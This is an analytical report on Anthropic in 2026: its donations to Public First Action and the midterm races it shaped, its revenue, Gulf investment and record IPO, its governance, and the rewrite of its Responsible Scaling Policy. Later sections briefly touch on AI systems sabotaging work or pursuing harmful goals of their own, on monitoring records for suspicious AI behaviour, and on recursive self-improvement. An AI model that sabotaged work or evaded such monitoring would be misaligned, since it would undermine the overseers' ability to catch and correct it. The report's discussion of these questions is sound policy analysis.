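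The announcement did not mention any conditions on the money. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, published by Bloomberg, treated it as money for election campaigns. Two months later, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had barred using the money to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. In July, Anthropic gave another $20 million and said neither gift could be used to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate.

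So it is wrong to say that Anthropic as a company paid for the attacks and endorsements of 2026, but the restriction is looser than it sounds. If Anthropic pays for polling and staff, Public First Action can spend more of its other donors' money on campaign advertising. A large gift for public education also increases the amount that a 501(c)(4) can spend on candidates before elections become its main activity. It can also be hard to tell education from campaigning. On the day of the first gift, when Senator Marsha Blackburn was running for governor of Tennessee, Public First Action announced advertisements about her work on children's online safety.

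Anthropic provided at most two fifths of Public First Action's funds, which passed $100 million with the company's second gift. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports a larger share, half of $80 million. But the group had announced that total in June, before the second gift, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

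Most of the other donors are unknown. By the spring, Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to its super PACs, and it was then the only AI non-profit doing this, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Keeping donors unnamed is hard to defend for a group whose main demand of AI companies is transparency.

People at Anthropic also gave money without the company's restriction. In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Amodei had given $1 million to Public First's super PAC. Several employees gave another $2.15 million in the same quarter. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted more than $880,000 in direct campaign donations from Anthropic employees by the end of March, compared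 with a little over $300,000 from employees of OpenAI, a larger company. Anthropic said the employees were acting as private citizens. Not all the money from Anthropic's leaders went to supporters of regulation or to Democrats. Shultz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* that Tom Brown, one of the founders, had become a donor to Republican causes by October.

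Lobbying costs much less than election spending. In 2024 Anthropic reported spending about $0.7 million on federal lobbying, OpenAI about $1.8 million and Meta about $24 million. Anthropic's lobbying spending rose quickly in 2025, but from such a low base that a single gift to Public First Action still equaled several years of its lobbying spending.

### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. He then ran for a Manhattan seat in Congress, and Leading the Future made him its main target. The group had spent $1.1 million against him by February, when Public First's Democratic arm spent its first $450,000 supporting him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the Democratic primary in June, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million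 and Public First about $15 million. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, making it the most expensive House primary of the year.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher. If Leading the Future wanted to keep the author of a state AI law out of Congress, it succeeded. But it did not gain a friendlier candidate, because Lasher had co-sponsored the same law and also wanted a moratorium on building data centres.

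The attacks may not have hurt Bores either. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). Calvin has an interest in this account, and the $15 million of advertising supporting Bores could also explain much of his rise. Nobody can separate the effect of the attacks from the effect of the support without knowing how Bores would have done if neither network had spent money on the race.

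### The general election

After June both networks became much more cautious. They had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores, according to Sledge's analysis of FEC records. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

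The largest expenditure on a close race was in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%. The nickname may have hurt Graham more than the advertising helped her, but Republicans were losing all over the country that night.

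In Florida's 25th District, the two networks backed opposing candidates. Public First's Republican arm spent $857,426 on Scott Singer, and Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $259,574 on the sitting congressman, Jared Moskowitz, by Sataua's count. Moskowitz won by 51.5% to 46.4%, although Public First's network spent more than three times as much on the race.

If money changed any result, it was most likely in a North Carolina primary, where a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. She beat a progressive challenger so narrowly that even a small effect from advertising could have been enough. But she also had the advantages of an incumbent, and the result doesn't show which of these factors mattered.

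A group that supports candidates in safe seats will win most of its races even if its advertisements change no votes, so Leading the Future's higher success rate doesn't mean its spending was more effective.

Democrats won both houses of Congress. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes candidates in several states who campaigned successfully against data centres. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That overstates the support for his cause, because voters angry about a nearby data centre may have no opinion on safety tests for frontier models.

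The AI networks were also far from the biggest spenders. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. Elon Musk alone put more than $445 million into the elections, mostly for Republicans, who lost Congress.

### Is Anthropic buying regulation?

Critics can point to Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and won a seat in Congress in November. Public First had transferred $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Public First also helped elect Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Anthropic is the largest known donor to the Public First network's non-profit, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave to the network's super PAC. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence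 Operation* (2026) includes Anthropic in a small group of AI donors who gave more than $180 million in "an open effort" to elect candidates who would advance their policies. Because of the restriction on the company's $40 million, this description fits Amodei's personal gift better.

Defenders see Anthropic's money as a small response to a large opposing fund. The timing supports them, since Leading the Future was six months old when Anthropic made its first gift. Anthropic's $40 million is also less than the $50 million that Andreessen and Horowitz gave to Leading the Future. But the two networks ended up much closer in size than this defence suggests. By the published counts, Public First spent more on the elections than Leading the Future did, and almost twice as much on the Bores race.

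A company may fear that its opponents will take over Congress and also hope for rules that suit it. By July, Anthropic was asking for more than the transparency it had supported in February, including a way for governments to block dangerous models. That power could hurt a competitor far more than a requirement to publish a safety plan.

Under Carpenter's test, critics would still have to show that the money moved policy away from the public interest. They can show that Anthropic acted deliberately, because it announced its aims, but they can't yet show an effect on federal law. By December 2026, the new Congress had not met, and the old one had passed neither Anthropic's preferred framework nor a general override of state laws. Most voters want more regulation of AI. They can be wrong about what is good for them, but their support makes it harder to argue that a company asking for regulation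 is diverting policy from the public's wishes.

### The same test for Leading the Future's donors

The donors to Leading the Future have at least as much to gain. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, including OpenAI, which Brockman helps run. Weaker state laws would save those companies money. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had feared this kind of capture. But a single national standard would also spare small companies from having to follow different laws in different states, so the donors' policy could be in the public interest even though they would profit from it.

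They are about as open about their intent as Anthropic is, but they don't always tell voters. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that an American Mission advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI. Gober's win is therefore weak evidence of what his voters think of AI policy, though he may still be grateful to the people who paid for the advertisement.

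Candidates have not reliably sided with Leading the Future after receiving its support. The network spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" after the election.

Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. That threshold helps the group's donors block federal rules, because a few dozen friendly senators are enough. But the donors also want a federal law that overrides state laws, and that would need 60 votes too. State laws stay in force until such a law passes.

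The spending might influence legislators through fear, even if it does not do so through gratitude. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, told WIRED that the network wanted to intimidate legislators into "not sticking their necks out" on AI safety, as the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports. This effect could be real but impossible to measure, because no election filing would show that a legislator had quietly dropped a bill after watching the Bores campaign. The spending did not deter Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop his AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won.

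## Revenue growth, Gulf investment and the stock market listing

Anthropic's two gifts to Public First Action totaled $40 million, about five hours of the company's revenue in the summer of 2026. Both groups of critics can cite the company's growth. Sacks's side can argue that a company with this much to protect has reason to want rules that keep others out, and safety advocates that it now has too much money at stake to slow down.

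### Revenue and losses

Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $5 billion by August, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*. It reached about $9 billion by year-end and over $47 billion in May 2026. When a company grows this fast, its run rate is well above the revenue it has booked.

Anthropic published better figures on 26 October 2026 in its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it sells shares to the public. The table uses prospectus figures reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* and Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

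| Period | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | Loss of $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | Loss of $8.06 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | Loss of $1.67 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | Profit of $0.97 billion |

Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

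Anthropic's 2024 revenue was below SB 53's $500 million limit, so when Newsom signed the bill, the company would still have qualified for the exemption it had supported. It can't have expected to benefit for long, since its 2025 revenue was nine times the limit.

The press has also reported much larger losses, including $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of that is an accounting effect. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into its shares, and when the company's value rises, the shares it owes are worth more. Accounting rules count the increase as a loss, although no cash leaves the company. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* explains the 2025 net loss of nearly $42 billion in the same way. The operating result is a better measure of whether Anthropic makes money selling Claude, and by the spring of 2026 it showed a profit.

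### Customers, suppliers and competitors

Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which pay according to how much they use its models. Much of its revenue comes from customers using the models to write software. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to the end of September 2026, up from about 950 the year before. These customers included more than half of the Fortune 500. Government agencies provided less than 1% of annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

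These customers can leave easily. Many have no long-term contract, and the five largest provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* notes that OpenAI was considering price cuts in June 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic did poorly against OpenAI in the third quarter because users disliked several of its models. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% that quarter.

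Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 also threaten Anthropic's margins. Any cloud company can run such a model, so competition pushes the price of using it toward the cost of computing. Anthropic has to charge enough to pay for training as well.

Anthropic can cut its costs much less easily than its customers can cut their spending. It has promised to buy computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) puts the total at roughly $500 billion and says Anthropic must pay under several of these deals whether or not it uses the computing. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts it at nearly $900 billion, though the totals depend on what one counts. Even the lower figure, spread evenly over ten years, is $50 billion a year, or about 75% of Anthropic's annualized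 third-quarter revenue.

If Anthropic delays a model for more safety tests and customers move to OpenAI, its revenue falls but it still has to pay most of its computing bill. This is probably the strongest commercial pressure on the company to be less cautious.

### Money from the Gulf

The American Bazaar, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic once turned down Saudi investment because of national security concerns. Amodei had also argued that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. Anthropic's leaders were absent when Musk, Altman and Huang joined Trump for a meeting with the Saudi crown prince in May 2025.

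Two months later, Amodei told staff in a Slack message obtained by WIRED that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, Amodei accepted that this would "enrich dictators" and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

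His main reason was competition. He estimated that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and wrote that without this money Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* also quotes him as wanting a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment".

That September, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, joined a $13 billion funding round that valued Anthropic at $183 billion. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The Qatari fund invested again, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*, and so did MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that already had a stake. Both rounds included many other investors, so the totals are a poor guide to how much came from the Gulf.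 Al-Monitor's *What Anthropic’s record $81 billion IPO means for Gulf investors* (2026) describes Gulf investors as "major players" by the time of the listing.

Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) notes that MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. A "purely financial" investment from MGX therefore needs more explanation than one from a pension fund. But under the share structure at the listing, the Gulf funds can't outvote the founders however many shares they buy, because shareholders other than the founders together have at most 49.9% of the votes. The remaining worry is that the funds could influence Anthropic without votes, since a company that hopes for another billion dollars from an investor has a reason not to annoy it.

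In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) made the obvious criticism that a company campaigning to keep AI away from repressive governments is partly owned by one. Anthropic, by contrast, turns away Chinese-controlled customers because of who owns them. Accepting Gulf investment is consistent with that policy on security, because a customer gets to use Claude and could copy its abilities, while a purely financial investor only gets a return. It is harder to reconcile morally, because a return on Anthropic's shares makes an authoritarian government richer, as Amodei admitted.

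Amodei's argument that Anthropic needed Gulf money was much stronger in 2025 than in 2026. Anthropic ended 2025 with about $20 billion in cash and short-term investments, after an operating loss of $8 billion. By the end of June 2026 it had about $132 billion, according to figures in Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Without any of the $65 billion round it would still have had at least $67 billion, so it could easily have refused the Gulf money in that round. It had large computing bills ahead, but by then it also had plenty of other investors to ask.

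There is some evidence that Gulf investment hasn't silenced Anthropic. In September 2026 it publicly reported a UAE-linked operation that had misused AI against the Muslim Brotherhood. *Anthropic flags UAE-linked misuse of AI targeting the Muslim Brotherhood* (Sergie, 2026) describes about 300 fake social media accounts and files on European lawmakers, journalists and UN officials. Outsiders can't know whether Anthropic would report every such case, but this report embarrassed the government behind one of its investors two months before the listing.

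### The listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering to date. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and four other companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, including employees' stock options. At the first day's closing price, that valuation was about $1.75 trillion, or $1.27 trillion counting only the shares already issued, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026).

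Anthropic had told these investors that it might not put their interests first. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the prospectus's warning that the company's structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". Anthropic also warned that it might delay or abandon business opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, and that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence.

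Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders, so the warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic will make the sacrifices. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety, thought the document played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. If he is right, this counts against the claim that Anthropic exaggerates danger whenever there is money to raise, because it tried to sound like a normal company when the largest sum was at stake.

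Investors don't seem to have expected Anthropic to sacrifice much profit. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might pay less for the stock because the company has a legal duty to balance profit against a public benefit. But orders came to about six times the shares available, a PitchBook analyst told The National.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* that Anthropic warned its public positions could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action". It feared investigations, rules that officials might apply selectively, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. It also listed the White House's reviews of new models among the risks, but expected to continue its political advocacy. The filing shows that Anthropic thinks this advocacy could hurt it. It doesn't show that Anthropic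 expects to lose from the laws it supports, because a company would be unlikely to mention the benefits of regulation in a list of risks.

Anthropic had already incurred one of these costs. When the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic switched the models off for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions.

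### Who controls Anthropic now

Public shareholders can't make Anthropic put profit first, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders together control the board. According to the Los Angeles Times, the founders get their voting majority from a special share, which they keep until about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a takeover slower.

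NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly but can choose directors who might. Mowshowitz adds that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

This last provision considerably weakens the structure as protection against commercial pressure, because the people who can overrule the trustees have large financial stakes in Anthropic and the trustees have none. The seven founders own about 10% of the company, worth roughly $20 billion each at the offer price, and the listing made thousands of employees millionaires. According to The Straits Times, the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. That reduces their personal gain from a higher share price, but the rest would still be worth about $4 billion each.

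The listing could also encourage caution. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) argues that investors may come to favour transparent safety practices, and that securities law could require independent audits of a company's critical safety controls, as it already does for many companies' financial controls. Investors have a reason to want this, because a serious accident could ruin the company. But their incentive is limited in the same way as the threat of a lawsuit, because they can lose no more than their shares are worth, however many people are hurt.

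### Does profit explain the safety talk?

Newcomer, a technology newsletter, rejects the view of Sacks and others in Silicon Valley that Anthropic's warnings are mainly a way to shut out competitors and advertise Claude. It points to the company's long record of worrying about AI. It also argues that supporting regulation has been good for business because it helps Anthropic recruit and keep researchers.

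The revenue figures support Newcomer's account of how the worry began. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, the year Amodei asked the Senate for compulsory safety tests. The company had hardly any sales to protect, so current profit can't have been the reason. This doesn't prove the worry was sincere, because Anthropic did hope for future sales.

Anthropic has made its motives harder to judge by saying that safety is good for business. Amodei told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), and the prospectus calls capability and safety "mutually reinforcing". If that is right, a company that cared only about money would do much of the same safety work, so we can learn much about Anthropic's motives only from precautions that lose it customers or money, or slow it down.

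### Has growth eroded the mission?

Safety advocates make almost the reverse accusation. They mostly accept that the founders were sincere, but say that the business has since changed what the company does. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI listed evidence for this in October 2026, including $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, weaker safety commitments, and a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place".

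Amodei answered with his own list, which included SB 53, the delay of Mythos, the Pentagon dispute, the refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies, and a gift of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic had given up a lot in these cases, but thought other considerations had forced several of the decisions.

The best evidence for erosion is in Anthropic's plans. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. A year earlier, Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, had said that AI systems helping to design their successors were one of his reasons for fear. Anthropic might still pursue this more carefully than others would.

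At the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise will be more credible once Anthropic has given up a quarter's growth to keep it.

Erosion is relevant to Anthropic's motives, though it isn't regulatory capture. The more the business has changed Anthropic, the less we can infer from its sincerity in 2023 about why it wants a particular law in 2026.

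### Which rules would raise Anthropic's profits

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take about 80 minutes to earn the $10 million needed for the compliance programme in the earlier hypothetical example. Compliance costs of that size no longer matter to it, so a rule can have a large effect on its profits only by affecting competitors or the models Anthropic can sell.

| Rule | Likely effect on Anthropic's profits | Reason |
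|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Almost none | Anthropic already publishes one |
| Yearly audits of every frontier developer | Small gain | The cost is trivial for Anthropic and heavier for a new company |
| Chip export controls | Some gain | They slow Chinese competitors |
| Strict limits on open-weight models | Large gain | They remove the cheapest substitutes for Claude |
| Liability for catastrophes | Loss | Anthropic has far more to lose than a startup |
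| Government power to block a model | Depends on the model | Blocking a competitor's model helps Anthropic; blocking its own costs sales |
| Limit on training for all developers | Unclear | It saves money and keeps competitors from catching up, but also slows growth |

Limits on open-weight models would probably help Anthropic most, but Amodei denies lobbying for a ban. If he or his lobbyists privately asked legislators for one, that would be much stronger evidence for Sacks's charge than anything in SB 53.

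The effect of a limit on training is the hardest to predict. Anthropic could sell its existing models for longer before a competitor made them obsolete, and use computing meant for training to serve customers instead. But investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion because they expect it to keep growing quickly, and it signed its computing contracts on the same assumption. A short limit might well raise its profits for a year or two, but a long one could leave it paying for data centres it doesn't need, especially if open-weight developers in other countries ignored the limit and caught up.

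## The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy and the critics who want more caution

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop making its models more capable whenever its safeguards fell behind, almost regardless of what its competitors did. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's statement welcoming British support for such policies, called this "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its own policy. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise with a narrower one that depends on what its competitors do.

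Safety advocates see the rewrite as evidence that Anthropic gives up precautions when they become expensive. Unlike Sacks, they think the danger is at least as great as Anthropic says.

### The promise to pause

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) planned to test a model each time the computing used to train it, adjusted for better methods, had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning early enough that this figure could still grow sixfold before the model became dangerous. If a model set off the warning and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training. It could resume once the safeguards were ready or once it had shown that the test was too cautious.

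This table compares that version with the last one before the rewrite and with version 3.0.

| | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must stop | A model nears the next safety level before the safeguards are ready | A new model is at least as capable as one that needs level 3 security, which isn't ready | It can't show that a highly capable model is safe enough and has a clear lead, or its safeguards are weaker than those of competitors who all have strong ones |
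| When it may resume | When the safeguards are ready | When the security is ready | When it has made the case for safety, matched its competitors or lost its lead |
| Effect of a careless competitor | None, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic might lower its own safeguards | Anthropic has no duty to stop |
| A model too dangerous for existing safeguards | Lock it down and consider deleting it | Use temporary safeguards, or else withdraw or delete it | No fixed procedure |
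| Preparation for a pause | Keep finances able to support one | Run exercises and warn staff | None required |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines a highly capable model, for now, as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Even with such a model, Anthropic has to delay in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally capable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case it must do at least as well.

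Neither covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is what safety advocates fear most. If Anthropic has a lead, its duty to delay ends when someone catches up, even if its model is no safer than before. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead. A clear lead may be rare, since GPT-5.5 followed Mythos Preview closely in the British hacking tests.

The last row matters more than it did in 2023. Anthropic would have found its huge computing contracts harder to justify if it still had to keep its finances ready for a pause.

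The rewrite, Version 3.0, turned an exception in the old policy into the general approach. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) already let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. In that case, Anthropic would admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The change was therefore less abrupt than the news coverage suggested. Semafor, for example, described the old policy as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training at a given threshold unless it was certain of safety.

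In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. By July, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* also stated that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the commitments don't cover. Any company is free to pause, so these additions indicate something about Anthropic's intentions but give outsiders nothing to enforce.

### Roadmaps and risk reports

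Anthropic now publishes more about its plans and risks in place of the old promise. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists its goals for security, preventing misuse of its models, and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). One goal in the first roadmap was to keep central records of all important AI development work and search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. Anthropic calls the goals public targets rather than hard commitments and says it will try not to lower them simply because it can't reach them.

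By April, Anthropic had met two of its goals, which were to launch ambitious security research projects and to complete an internal report on data retention. These were easy to meet, since a company can launch a project without achieving anything. Anthropic then replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report on its public models and on any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. The report must estimate the danger that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, and Anthropic must describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

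These reports could be more useful to outsiders than the old promise, under which Anthropic decided for itself whether a model had reached a threshold and the public had little way to check. But a report can accurately describe a serious danger without anyone having to act on it.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. In February, Anthropic only had to consult the trust before choosing the reviewers. Two months later it gave the trust the power to approve them and to request reviews. This answers part of the complaint about Anthropic's governance, but the chief executive and another company officer still make the main decision on whether a model is safe enough, and the founders can still overrule the trust with the employees' support.

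### Would stopping alone make things worse?

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. First, tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Claude passed most of the quick biology knowledge tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high either. Second, the US federal government had become less interested in regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at later levels. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

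Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to comply. It says it chose to admit the problem instead, which was more honest.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* identifies a collective action problem as Anthropic's main justification for not stopping when it can't meet a standard. The argument is that if Anthropic stops and others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and Anthropic loses its ability to do safety research on the newest models. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

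An invented example shows when this argument holds. Suppose Anthropic's models add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and its competitors' models add 8. If Anthropic stops, its 2 points disappear, so stopping makes the world more dangerous only if the loss of its research and influence adds more than 2 points to the competitors' 8. If Anthropic's presence makes competitors hurry, stopping will also reduce their 8 points.

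Nobody has measured these effects. Anthropic can point out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies now use similar filters against biological weapons. Its critics can point out that AI companies watch one another closely and keep releasing stronger models. Both effects are probably real, but Anthropic has an interest in believing that its effect on safety practices is larger.

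Critics can also point out that Anthropic's 2026 policy allows almost exactly the comparison with other companies' models that the company rejected in 2023. Anthropic then refused to count those models when measuring the risk from its own, because doing so could lead to a "race to the bottom". It wrote that other models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

The new rule also does little if everyone follows it. Suppose OpenAI and Google adopted it, and all three companies, including Anthropic, were close together with weak safeguards. None would have to stop, because none would have a clear lead or face competitors who all had strong safeguards. If all three already had strong safeguards, the rule would help keep them in place. It therefore preserves good behaviour better than it creates it, which is why Anthropic says the best solution is probably outside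 governance of all frontier developers.

Supporters of a general pause agree that one company can't solve the problem, but they conclude that every company should stop. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it, and they call for an international halt. If they are right, Anthropic's greater caution relative to its competitors matters little, and its example may do harm by making the building of superintelligence look responsible. Shapira made a similar complaint after Sacks's post in 2025.

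### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Some safety advocates also accuse Anthropic of breaking an earlier understanding that it would keep up with the most capable models but not surpass them. The public record supports a weaker claim. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic said that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress. But it also argued there that safety research needs large models, and in the policy published that September it said it did not aim to prohibit the development of more dangerous models. It promised to stop if safeguards were missing, but did not promise never to lead.

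The dispute became heated in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and claimed that its largest version beat competing models on most common tests. People in the AI safety community then said that the company's leaders had privately given them, or others, the impression that Anthropic would not release a model that meaningfully advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Outsiders can't check these conversations, and a listener may hear a promise when a leader is describing a current intention.

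The claim that Anthropic broke a public promise on this point is therefore too strong, but the company's attitude has clearly changed. In 2022 it held back a model partly to avoid starting a race, while in 2025 Amodei defended taking Gulf money as a way to stay at the frontier. The comment that "you can't do safety from second place", which Calvin quoted in October 2026, goes further. People who took jobs at Anthropic or defended it because of its earlier restraint have reason to feel misled.

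### Do the commitments weaken when they bind?

Some of the critics' best evidence is the timing of the policy's revisions. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define level 4 before training any model that reached level 3. It dropped this general commitment in March 2025 and activated its level 3 safeguards in May. By then it had described some of the abilities that would call for level 4 safeguards, but not the safeguards themselves.

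On 14 May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed the level 3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as employees with regular access to the systems that run a model. All its models were still at level 2 then, and level 3 first applied at most 17 days later. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that a few employees capable of theft added little to it. That may be correct, but the argument would have been more convincing a year earlier, when level 3 was not about to apply.

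The 2026 rewrite followed a similar pattern. On 10 February, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, one of the policy's thresholds. But it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with the much more demanding one about doubling the pace of AI progress.

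However, crossing the old threshold wouldn't have required a pause. The threshold required level 3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that the model was unlikely to pursue harmful goals of its own. Anthropic had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which addressed some of the same questions.

Anthropic revised the new threshold again in July. Under the revision, a model does not cross it if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. The reasoning is that a steady trend may well continue without a sudden acceleration. But if ordinary research became harder while AI did more of it, overall progress could look steady, and Anthropic would have no duty to delay even if AI was doing most of the work.

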